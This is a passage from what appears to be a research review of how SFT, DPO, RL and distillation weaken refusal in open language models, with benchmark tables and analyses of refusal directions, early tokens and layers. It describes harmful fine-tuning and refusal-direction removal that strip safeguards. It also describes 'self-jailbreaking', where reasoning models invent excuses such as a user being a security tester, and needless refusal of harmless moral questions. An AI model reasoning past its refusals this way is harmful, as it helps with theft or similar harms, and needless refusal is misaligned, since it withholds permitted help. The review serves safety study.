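In both branches, the harmful-response rate fell steeply with SFT and rose again with DPO. On SORRY-Bench, the final Instruct model looks almost as safe as the SFT checkpoint, at 3.9% against 3.0%. That gap is only four answers and is within run-to-run variation, since a second run of the SFT checkpoint with the same settings also gave 3.9%. The other two columns show a real decline in safety. On AILuminate, the rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8%, while the repeat run differed by only 0.6 points. When scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, the rate rose by about ten points.

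Most of that rise came with DPO. Lu and colleagues also found that DPO on general preference data reduced refusal in their controlled runs, so the pattern is not limited to OLMo 3. The cause could be the preference data or the DPO loss, and comparing the checkpoints can't show which.

RL did not consistently weaken refusal further. In the Think branch, the rate of compliance with harmful requests fell after RL on both test sets and with both judges. In the Instruct branch, it hardly changed. These results fit the idea that RL does little damage to refusal, but the RL stage started from a checkpoint that had already lost some of its refusal behaviour, and any harmful requests in the RL training data would have given the model more practice in refusing.

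The RL-Zero models show how much the data and objective matter. They share a starting point, but on SORRY-Bench four of them complied with harmful requests less often than the base model, and one, the general version, complied much more often. The base model had no refusal training, so none of these changes is a loss of refusal behaviour. The comparison is also uneven, because the base model received each request as plain text to continue, while the RL-Zero models received it in chat format. A model that has learned to answer requests will produce more usable harmful answers than one that rambles, which may explain the general version's higher rate.

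The final Think model gave more harmful answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). Learning to reason is one possible cause, but the branches also had different training data and objectives. The test also allowed the Think models up to 12,000 tokens per answer and the Instruct models only 1,024, which gave the Think models more room for harmful detail.

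These intervals account only for the choice of test prompts. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point gap between seeds, so a five-point difference between two single runs could be partly due to chance.

### Thinking on and off at the same weights

A reasoning model can give more harmful answers than an ordinary one even if training has not removed any of its safety behaviour. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, can be switched between writing out its reasoning before answering and answering directly. The same researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3 in both modes. Both modes use the same weights, so training cannot explain a difference between them.

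| Qwen3 size (weights) | Both test sets, Claude judge, off → on | SORRY-Bench, own judge, off → on | AILuminate, Llama Guard 2, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% → 52.8% | 68.8% → 82.8% | 20.1% → 33.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% → 40.8% | 50.6% → 72.8% | 9.3% → 21.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% → 18.9% | 31.3% → 53.2% | 4.3% → 10.1% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% → 20.0% | 37.1% → 58.6% | 3.6% → 9.1% |

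Switching on thinking raised the harmful-response rate at every model size and with every judge, although the 1.7-point increase for the largest model under the Claude judge was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The size of the increase varied widely between judges, and SORRY-Bench's own judge put it at 21.5 points for the same model. In the study's tests with reworded requests, that judge scored the written reasoning as well as the answer. If it also did so here, it would have counted harmful material that appeared only in the reasoning. When the researchers counted a response as harmful if either the reasoning or the answer was, the increase under the Claude judge grew to between 5.2 and 13.4 points.

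The gap between the OLMo 3 branches is no larger than some of these rises, so it could come largely from the way the Think model answers, even if both branches kept the same tendency to refuse. Testing the Think checkpoints with their reasoning suppressed would help check this. *Self-Jailbreaking* cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models became substantially safer when forced not to think.

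Reasoning models also sometimes reach their output limit before they answer. VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-3B, finished only 63.8% of its AILuminate answers. Of those, 18.3% were harmful, compared with 15.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, so reasoning training seems to have made the model less safe. Counting the unfinished answers as safe would lower its rate to 11.7% and make the training appear to have improved safety. The reported rates therefore exclude unfinished answers.

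### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (June 2026) studied reasoning models that their developers had trained by SFT on worked reasoning, by RL, or by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output. Distillation of this kind is also a form of SFT, so the SFT and distilled models differ mainly in their training data. The researchers compared each model with an instruction-tuned baseline on refusal, bias, toxic language, privacy and moral judgment.

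The SFT group changed most on average, and much of the change was needless refusal. In one test, models judge everyday conduct as "wrong" or "not wrong", such as telling a scared younger brother that the dentist will hurt. The instruction-tuned models almost never declined the short questions. The SFT models declined 82.73% of them, the distilled models 32.00%, and the RL models 15.77%.

The SFT models refused more often but did not protect personal information better. In the privacy test, the prompt contained people's personal details, then three examples of declining to reveal them, then a request for another person's details. The instruction-tuned models disclosed those details 22.36% of the time, and the SFT models did so 82.72% of the time.

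The smallest models, with 1.5 billion weights, offer the clearest view, because the researchers compared one model of each kind with the same baseline.

| Model | Training | MATH500 accuracy | Average toxicity score (0–100) | Stereotyped answers | Harmless moral questions declined | KL divergence, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | baseline | 49.8% | 11.9 | 16.0% | 0.0% | n/a |
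| s1.1-1.5B | SFT | 42.4% | 40.4 | 15.6% | 100.0% | 409.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL | 87.2% | 23.6 | 43.0% | 46.4% | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | distillation | 82.8% | 23.3 | 39.0% | 49.8% | 26.6 |

The KL divergence here runs from the reasoning model to the baseline, the reverse of the direction in the forgetting law of Shenfeld and colleagues. It is also summed over every token, so a model that writes long reasoning will score high even if each token changes little. Still, the SFT model moved about twenty times as far as the RL model on moral questions. It also ended up worse at mathematics than the baseline, so heavy learning of the new task can't explain its changes, though it might explain those in the SFT models tested by Cho and colleagues.

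Some of the recorded refusals are probably not real refusals. The small SFT model's refusal rate on the short moral questions dropped from 100% to zero when the prompt included five worked examples. A model that objected to the questions would be unlikely to stop after seeing a few example verdicts, so the small model may have just failed to answer in the required form. This explanation does not cover the larger SFT models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, which still declined 81.1% and 90.2% of the questions when given the same five examples.

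The 15.77% average for RL is also hard to interpret, because it comes almost entirely from one model. DeepScaleR declined 46.4% of the harmless questions, while the other two RL models declined 0.2% and 0.7%. DeepScaleR appears to have inherited this behaviour from the distilled model in the last row of the table, which its developers started from. That model declined 49.8%, so RL lowered the share slightly.

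The choice of baselines also affects the ranking. The published averages compare each group with the mean of all five instruction-tuned models, although the groups had different starting points. By that comparison, toxicity under a neutral system prompt rose by 24.2 points for SFT and 13.7 for RL. Comparing each model with its own listed baseline gives increases of 18.0 points for SFT and 21.7 for RL, which reverses the order. With a system prompt that forbade toxic language, SFT remained worse, with an increase of 22.2 points compared with 14.1 for RL.

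The study does not show how the three methods rank on refusal of harmful requests, because the researchers tested refusal only on the distilled models and their baselines. The safety score fell from 80% to 20%. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the company built the small Qwen and Llama distillations on pretrained models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had little safety behaviour to lose in tests by Cho and colleagues. Comparing the model built on it with an instruction-tuned model makes the loss look much greater than it was.

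### Models that reason past a refusal

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studies how training an aligned model on harmless mathematics or code reasoning affects refusal. It tested nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful requests of StrongREJECT. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of the requests, compared with less than 5% for the non-reasoning models.

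That contrast depends partly on a strict scoring rule. GPT-5 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, even for a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. Qi and colleagues counted only a 5 as harmful. The earlier question about the starting point also applies to the two distilled DeepSeek models.

The s1.1 models are better evidence, because their developers started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and used only about 1,000 reasoning examples. The 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the requests. It excused harmful requests with phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical". The researchers searched its training data for these phrases and found none.

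In roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the written reasoning contained a made-up excuse for helping. When a user asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, for example, the excuse was that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. The researchers call this self-jailbreaking, after the jailbreak prompts that users write to get round a model's refusals. The other harmful answers came about in some other way.

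They argue that this differs from catastrophic forgetting, because the models still know which requests are harmful. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the models correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning. When asked directly whether the StrongREJECT requests were safe, they called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. That second figure is weak evidence, since every request in the set is harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%. A model could also learn from pretraining text that theft is harmful, and keep that knowledge while losing its disposition to refuse help with theft.

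A further test suggests that s1.1-7B kept the ability to refuse, since the researchers could make it refuse more often without any new training. They took cases in which the model had already reasoned its way to helping, and changed its internal activations so that it represented the request as more harmful. The stronger the change, the more often the model refused.

It is less clear whether RL causes the same problem. Two of the nine models are listed as trained by RL alone. One, Nvidia's Nemotron, was built on a distilled DeepSeek model, so its behaviour may come from the earlier distillation. That leaves UniReason, a 14-billion-parameter model, as the main evidence that RL on harmless reasoning can produce self-jailbreaking without SFT on reasoning examples. Comparing UniReason with its exact starting checkpoint, using the same prompts and judge, would be more informative than comparing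 all nine models.

A small amount of safety data prevented most of the damage from SFT. The researchers retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model, adding 50 examples of reasoning about harmful requests to the 1,000 ordinary ones. The retrained model's harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% for s1.1-7B, and its scores on mathematics and science questions did not fall. About 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway.

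The protection was weaker against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, the retrained model gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time, down from 90.7%. More examples of the same kind may not help much. In a similar experiment with Llama models, the rate was 24.6% with 50 safety examples and 21.4% with a method that used the full set of 1,000. The researchers suggest that the safety examples need to include disguised requests as well as plain ones.

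## What changes in the outputs, activations and weights as refusal is lost

Two models that comply with the same harmful requests can differ internally. One may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, while the other still does but complies anyway. Both would have the same refusal rate, so researchers also examine the probability a model gives each token of an answer, its activations (the numbers it computes to produce those probabilities) and the changes in its weights.

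### The first tokens of an answer

The best-known study of this kind, by Qi and colleagues in 2024, used Llama 2 and the first Gemma models, which are now old. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see how much depended on those words, the researchers made the base version, which had no safety training, begin its replies with a refusal phrase. This reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

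A base model learns in pretraining that a sentence beginning "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom leads into the requested instructions. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely. Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token on prewritten harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two models was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, a pattern they named shallow safety alignment.

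Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. When the researchers made Llama-2-7B-Chat start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful help 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the figure was 57.0%. They suggest this happens because the model gets little practice during training in recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example answers rarely start one with harmful instructions and then refuse, and in RL, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever samples a harmful opening.

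Harmful fine-tuning also mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In the six-step run that raised Llama 2's harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, the loss and gradient at the start of training were much larger on the first few tokens of the harmful answers than on later ones. The KL divergence from the fine-tuned model to the original, measured on the fine-tuned model's own replies, also grew fastest at the first few tokens.

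To test whether the change in these tokens causes the loss of refusal, Qi and colleagues designed a version of SFT that restrains it. Their method multiplies the gradient at token position $t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(\beta_t\,\Delta_t),\qquad \Delta_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the restraint. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every weight is 1 and the method behaves like ordinary SFT. As the model makes a training token more likely than the aligned model did, the weight falls. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely as it was, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 later on. Training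 therefore almost stops changing the opening but continues to change the rest of the answer.

| Fine-tuning data for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful-response rate before | After ordinary SFT | After restrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Conversations that teach total obedience | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
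| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Gemma's results were similar, with a rate of only 1.9% after restrained SFT on harmful examples. The restraint had little effect on how well Llama 2 learned to write summaries or queries, but its GSM8K accuracy rose from 25.5% to only 37.4%, compared with 41.7% under ordinary SFT. In these runs, most of the loss of refusal required a change in the first five tokens. The later tokens of the harmful answers still affected training almost fully, so the restrained model would probably still comply if someone wrote the opening for it.

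Shallowness doesn't fully explain why refusal is so easy to remove, though. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful request is followed by up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. When they forced this model to start its reply with harmful text, it gave a harmful answer only 2.8% to 4.5% of the time. It also lost less safety than the original when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke its refusals. Shallowness also fits reasoning models less well, because their replies open with reasoning and the decision to refuse may come hundreds of tokens later.

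### The refusal direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. At each layer it holds a list of several thousand activations for every token. Researchers treat this list as a point in space, so that a pattern of activation becomes a direction. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction with a large effect on refusal in each of 13 open models. To find such a direction, one averages the activations over a set of harmful prompts and subtracts the average over harmless ones:

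$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token position. Removing this direction from the activations made the models refuse almost no harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later studies found that refusal involves several directions, so a single direction is an approximation.

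To track refusal during fine-tuning, researchers recompute $r$ at each checkpoint and compare it with the original. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The length of $r$ shows how far apart the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts are. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) fine-tuned three models for ten epochs on a mixture of logic problems and dialogue. In all three, $r$ turned steadily away from its original direction, with the largest shift after about one epoch. *RefusalGuard* tracked a set of refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. As the harmful-response rate rose, harmful prompts activated the original directions less and less, and the directions themselves drifted.

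Later evidence suggests that drift is a weaker measure of lost safety than these curves imply. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with the aligned models they came from. Among models built on the same 1-billion-weight Llama, the cosine ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 but was only weakly related to the loss of safety. Some models with a cosine near 1 had still become much less safe.

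In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. On 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, Llama's harmful-response rate started at 5.8% and ended between 19.6% and 52.1%, depending on the order of the tasks. Training on the science questions first raised the rate only to 10.4%, but sequences that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average.

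The researchers then mixed 500 replay examples, mostly harmful requests, into each task's data. In one version, the model trained on supplied answers, which were refusals for the harmful requests. In the other, it trained to match the original model's raw token scores on the same examples. The table shows averages over three task orders.

| Model | Training | Harmful-response rate | Cosine with original direction | Length of direction |
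|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | none (original) | 52.1% | 1.000 | 2.89 |
| Mistral | tasks only | 69.6% | 0.737 | 2.08 |
| Mistral | tasks and supplied answers | 1.0% | 0.718 | 2.44 |
| Mistral | tasks and matching the original | 46.7% | 0.976 | 2.92 |
| Llama | none (original) | 5.8% | 1.000 | 2.77 |
| Llama | tasks only | 38.3% | 0.891 | 2.43 |
| Llama | tasks and supplied answers | 1.2% | 0.827 | 2.51 |
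| Llama | tasks and matching the original | 4.9% | 0.995 | 2.79 |

In both models, the training that produced the fewest harmful answers rotated the refusal direction furthest from its original position. Rotation can therefore mean that a model has stopped refusing or that it has learned to refuse in another way. The direction's length is no better a guide, because it shrank both when models lost refusal and when they gained it.

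Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also removed each Llama model's own refusal direction and counted how many refusals disappeared. The original model lost 69% of its refusals, the model trained to match it lost 71%, and the model trained on supplied answers lost only 6%, so that last model's new refusals hardly depended on its refusal direction. Some of the extra refusals were of harmless prompts, especially for Mistral, which refused 13.0% of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts before training on supplied answers and 66.4% after.

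### Whether the last layers cause the loss

Guo, Chen and colleagues argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026) that when harmless fine-tuning removes refusal, the model's middle layers still carry the information that a request is harmful, but its last layers no longer convert that information into a refusal. They call this conversion "routing".

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca for five epochs, or 25 steps. The released Llama model's harmful-response rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Llama versions already trained on 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples rose from 0% to 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively. When the 100 examples were those whose gradients were least similar to the gradients of harmful examples, the released model's rate still reached 52.7%. A few unusual examples may therefore worsen the loss of refusal, as He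 and colleagues found, but it can happen without them.

These were harsh runs that updated all the weights at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. The released Llama model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA instead, its harmful-response rate ended at 2.4%, below its starting rate.

To find where the weights had changed in ways that matter for refusal, Guo and colleagues measured Fisher sharpness. In plain words, this is how much a small change in the weights could alter the probability of a given answer, if the change went in the most sensitive direction. For each of 100 safety prompts, they computed the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability of a refusal. For one block of weights, the sharpness is

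$$A = \max_{\|v\|=1}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i\cdot v)^2$$

where $v$ is a direction in which the weights could move. The typical change in log-probability for a small step in the worst direction is proportional to $\sqrt{A}$.

Safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. By this measure, refusals became roughly ten times less sensitive to a small change in the weights. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, the middle layers became flatter still, but the sharpness of one weight matrix in the last layer rose 11.2-fold. A weight change of the same size could then shift the log-probability of a refusal about 3.3 times as much. For science questions, the sharpness of the same matrix rose only 1.2-fold. Wang and colleagues use a related idea, a flat region, to explain why safety is lost slowly and then suddenly.

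A weakness of this evidence is that the gradient of a log-probability is close to zero when the model is nearly certain to give the answer, and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Sharpness for refusals would therefore fall when a model learns to refuse and rise when it stops, whatever the reason. The location of the change is more informative, since the middle layers did not follow this pattern.

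The researchers also applied the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, to the activations of earlier layers to see which word the model would output if it stopped there. In the aligned model, the scores for refusal words overtook those for compliant words near the last layers. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose, but those for compliant words rose earlier and went higher.

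Guo and colleagues copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one as both processed the same request. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. A large recovery would occur almost regardless of where the damage was, because the last layer's activations directly produce the scores for the next token, and copying them brings across nearly everything the aligned model computed in earlier layers. The result is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that the last layer causes the failure.

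Lee and colleagues used the same technique to find the earliest layer that restored at least half of the maximum possible recovery. They took the maximum to be the recovery from copying the last layer. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples, the earliest such layer was about halfway through the network. The layers above it had also changed during fine-tuning, but they could still turn the aligned model's activations into a refusal. This suggests that much of the damage was in the lower half of the network, not in the last layers. The two studies used different training data and differed in whether they trained all the weights. Lee and colleagues also copied the activations for every token of the answer, while Guo and colleagues did so only for the first.

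Lee and colleagues then tested whether protecting the damaged layers would preserve refusal. They repeated the harmful fine-tuning on Llama with the first 18 layers frozen, leaving only the upper 14 trainable. The model still refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and the point at which copying restored refusal moved up to between layers 27 and 28. Freezing also failed on the other five models they tested. In Llama, it preserved refusal when they fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, but not on 25. Fine-tuning seems able to remove refusal by changing whichever layers are left trainable, so refusal may also be vulnerable in layers other than those damaged in a particular run.

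A very small part of the weight update can cause the loss of refusal. Lee and colleagues took the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights and split each matrix of differences into components, ranked by size. After short fine-tuning runs that changed only the attention weights, removing the two largest components restored refusal in four models. On Llama, this repair became less effective when they made ordinary changes to the training settings, and it failed when they deliberately spread the update over more components.

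### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared internally

Models that have lost refusal to the same degree can also differ according to how they lost it. In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (April 2026), Kabir and Tiganj used SFT and RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests, with 64 harmful prompts for each. The SFT data paired the prompts with harmful answers. In RL, a judge model gave higher rewards to answers that broke a safety policy more seriously. They made a third version without any training by removing the refusal direction from the weights. On two sets of harmful test requests, all three versions scored about 4.5 to 5, where 5 is most harmful, while the original Qwen model scored 1.0 and 1.6.

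The RL models still rated harmful requests as policy violations that a safe assistant should refuse, about as strongly as the original models did. The SFT models mostly lost this ability. Kabir and Tiganj then told the models to consider whether the request was unsafe before answering.

| Model | Harmfulness score, plain request | Score with the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen after RL | 4.99 | 1.53 |
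| Qwen after SFT | 4.54 | 4.29 |
| Llama after RL | 4.98 | 2.56 |
| Llama after SFT | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The RL models' activations stayed close to the original model's in the early layers and diverged mainly in the later ones, while the SFT models' activations diverged much more and throughout the network. The RL models also kept much more of the original model's separation between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction.

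The researchers tried to repair the models by adjusting each activation along that direction to match the original model's, leaving everything else unchanged. The repair worked well on the models with the direction removed, as expected if that was all they had lost. It partly restored refusal in the RL models and had almost no effect on the SFT models. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that RL left most of the safety structure in place and changed how the model acts on it, while SFT caused damage spread across the network.

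The SFT runs, however, did too much damage to be a good test of SFT in general. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.6% to 0.7%, and its score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 68.3% to zero. After RL, it scored 81.5% and 68.9%. A model that can no longer do school mathematics has probably lost most of what it learned in instruction training, so its poor judgments about harmful requests are not surprising. The three methods were matched on harmfulness but not on how much they damaged the model's other abilities. The SFT experiments by Lee and colleagues also show that a small edit can sometimes repair a model after SFT, although they edited the weights rather than the activations.

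The comparison also used a reward for harmful answers, so it cannot show what happens inside a model that loses some refusal during RL on mathematics. But it suggests that refusal is a general behaviour. When Kabir and Tiganj used RL to train models on only eight prompts from one category of harm, such as deception, the models became harmful across 16 categories, with an average score of about 4.6. Training on privacy violations was the main exception.

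### Erased or overridden

Later training can erase what safety training added to the weights, or it can override refusal by leaving those additions in place but outweighed by something else. To tell which happened, researchers need to compare the damaged model with one that never had safety training. Several findings that seem to show that the additions survive look weaker after that comparison.

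Models damaged by fine-tuning still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of aligned models and applied it, unchanged, to the same models after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was between 0.75 and 0.995. But classifiers trained on the activations of base models, which had no safety training, had AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, almost as high as the 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. The ability to tell the two kinds of request apart comes largely from pretraining, so its survival is weak evidence that safety training has survived.

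The same problem affects tests that supply the opening of a refusal. When Guo and colleagues made their fine-tuned Llama models begin with "I'm sorry", the harmful-response rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version that had trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version that had trained on about 10,000. They argue that safety knowledge survived, since the phrase adds none. But Qi and colleagues got a similar drop from base models with no safety training. The difference between Guo's two versions is better evidence because the phrase worked much better after more safety training, although that version also started from a lower rate.

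Fast relearning is the strongest argument that fine-tuning overrides refusal rather than erasing it. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. But the 5,000-example runs had cut the Llama models' MMLU scores to between 28% and 31%, little better than guessing. If a model in that state can learn to refuse from 50 examples, refusal may just be easy to teach. Neither this test nor the relearning test by Ung and colleagues included the necessary control, a model without the earlier safety training that is given the same examples. The replay experiment by Hsiung and colleagues came close to this. The model with earlier safety training ended up much safer than the one without, so some effect of the original training lasts through later fine-tuning.

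Older work looked at the reverse case, in which safe training removes unsafe behaviour. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, first gave models some safety training, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of biased, toxic or harmful examples, safe examples and ordinary tasks. They then trained the models on safe examples only. For each example in the mixture, they compared the model's output with the original answer, and defined forgetting as the drop in this similarity:

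$$r(t) = s\big(f(x,\theta_{t_0}),\,y\big) - s\big(f(x,\theta_t),\,y\big)$$

Here $f(x,\theta)$ is the model's output for context $x$, $y$ is the answer it was trained on, $s$ measures word overlap, and $t_0$ is the step at which safe training began. The 7-billion-weight LLaMA forgot the unsafe examples much faster than the other examples. This gap was smaller in smaller models and absent in the smallest, a GPT-2 model with about 0.3 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at separating examples by meaning, so training on safe answers interferes mainly with the answers that contradict them. Consistent with this, the gap also disappeared when the safe examples covered a different kind of harm from the unsafe ones.

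When Zhao and colleagues alternated between training LLaMA on biased and unbiased examples, the model became biased again as soon as the biased examples returned, and over several rounds it became more biased than before. Safe training had suppressed the bias without removing it, much as harmful fine-tuning seems to suppress refusal. This suggests that fast loss and fast return are common in behaviours learned through fine-tuning, not just safety behaviours.

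The evidence suggests that short training runs override refusal rather than erase it, since small repairs to the weights can restore refusal and models relearn it quickly. The evidence for overriding is weaker for long or aggressive SFT, where general ability also collapses and some of what safety training added may be gone. No study has yet measured how much safety training a model needs to recover refusal at successive checkpoints, which would show whether overriding gradually becomes erasure.

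### How the original safety training shapes refusal

How a model first learned to refuse also affects what later training has to override. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) looked for a refusal direction in the released checkpoints of an OLMo model. It found no working direction in the base model but did find one in the SFT checkpoint, and that direction hardly changed through DPO and RL. Removing it reduced refusals much less in the SFT checkpoint than in the later ones. The later models therefore seem to have depended more on this direction, although comparing released checkpoints can't show which stage caused the change.

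Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared methods more directly. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse, using three methods on each: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. The two SFT versions used the same 20,000 prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they used a smaller set of 11,179 prompts for it, and some of its differences from SFT may come from the data.

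In all three model families, the refusal directions after ordinary SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle to later layers after ordinary SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after ordinary SFT was a single attention head, which moves information between tokens, and it worked against refusal. After SFT with reasoning, it was a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and it promoted refusal. Gemma and Qwen had different patterns, so the training method alone does not determine which component has the largest effect.

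Llama also seems to use some of the same activations for refusal and for general ability. When Nguyen and colleagues pushed the SFT version's activations along the refusal direction, its accuracy on 200 MMLU questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and to zero when they doubled the push. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed under similar treatment. Training on a new task might damage refusal more in a model with this overlap, but the study did not fine-tune the models further, so it did not test this or whether any of the three methods makes refusal last longer. Small differences between the methods may not be meaningful, because two runs of the same Gemma checkpoint gave different results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

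## Mathematical explanations of fast forgetting

Measurements inside a model can show where refusal is lost, but not why a few training steps are enough to remove it. There are three proposed mathematical explanations for this speed, based on the size of the pretraining data, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, and the way safety training spreads its effect over the tokens of an answer. A separate analysis from May 2026 connects weight updates to the probability of refusing, which makes the three theories easier to compare. None of the papers fits its formula to a refusal curve measured step by step, so the tests are indirect.

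### Elasticity

A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because likely tokens can have short codes. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten, so a lower training loss means a shorter compressed text. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a model as a single compressor for all of its training data: the pretraining text $D_1$, a much smaller set of safety data $D_2$, and new fine-tuning data $D_3$. They assume that the three sets are unrelated, that a model of limited size stores only the beginnings of answers exactly, and that in each set a few answers are very common and most are rare. The compressor's probabilities are then an average over the three sets, weighted by size. Their main result is

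$$\frac{dC_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{dC_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining data and the safety data, respectively. The bars give a data set's size, so $l$ is the amount of new data relative to the safety data, and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as safety data, new data disturb the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a data set's size corresponds to a spring's stiffness and the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

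They call this property elasticity. They also expect a "rebound", in which a model with more safety training initially returns to its pretrained behaviour faster when later training works against the safety training. The forgetting curve should fall steeply, then flatten as the model nears its pretrained behaviour.

To test the rebound, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe data started out safer, lost their safety faster over the first unsafe examples and ended up less safe. They saw the same pattern when they trained the models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining showed the same pattern.

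These results have simpler explanations. A higher safety score can drop further, and a larger model usually learns more from each example, whatever the example teaches. The theorem also assumes unrelated data, but the unsafe answers directly contradict the safe ones.

Another experiment compared moving forwards and backwards along the same training run. The researchers trained Llama models on a data set in three parts, saved a checkpoint after each part, and then trained each checkpoint on answers written by the others. Training towards an earlier checkpoint's answers gave a lower training loss than training towards a later one's in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss depends on how predictable the target text is, so the result may only mean that the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers.

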